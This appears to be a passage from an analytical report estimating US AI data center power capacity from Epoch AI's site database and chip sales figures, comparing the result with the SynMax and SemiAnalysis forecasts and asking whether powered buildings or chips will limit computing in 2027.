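Epoch AI's site database can't provide the first quantity for the whole country because it is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 44% of global AI computing capacity in September 2026, across 86 sites. By late November it had 99 sites. It generally leaves out sites that will have less than about 100 MW of IT power when complete (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). A year earlier it had 13 sites and covered about 15% of the world's capacity, so much of the growth in its totals comes from Epoch AI documenting more sites rather than from new construction.

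Chip sales data cover more of the market. Manufacturers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, while the sites in the database were running 5.2 million in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. The coverage estimate treats the other 15 million as running at sites outside the database, because it assumes that chips start work about three months after they are sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, so it can't show how many are waiting for power.

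Sales figures provide a rough check on construction in 2026. If sales grow 2.5 times a year, the latest year accounts for about 60% of all capacity ever sold, so 2025 sales were about 12 million H100-equivalents. If chips come online three months after they are sold, those coming online in 2026 were sold from October 2025 through September 2026, and total about 24 million at the same growth rate. If 72% of them go to the US, those 17 million would need 14 GW of IT power at Abilene's ratio of power to computing capacity, or 18 GW for whole sites.

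That is between SynMax's forecast for all US data centers, 14 to 16 GW, and SemiAnalysis' 21 GW, but it is too uncertain to show which is more accurate. Most of the sales estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which gives a range of 12 to 27 GW. Some new chips also go into existing buildings.

If sales keep growing at the same rate, chips equivalent to about 43 million H100s would be ready for use in the US in 2027. The 25 GW forecast leaves room for only 18 to 32 million. Either sales growth will slow, some chips will replace older ones or wait for power, or developers will open more than 25 GW. On present trends, a shortage of powered buildings looks more likely to limit American computing in 2027 than a shortage of chips, though a serious disruption in chip production could reverse this.
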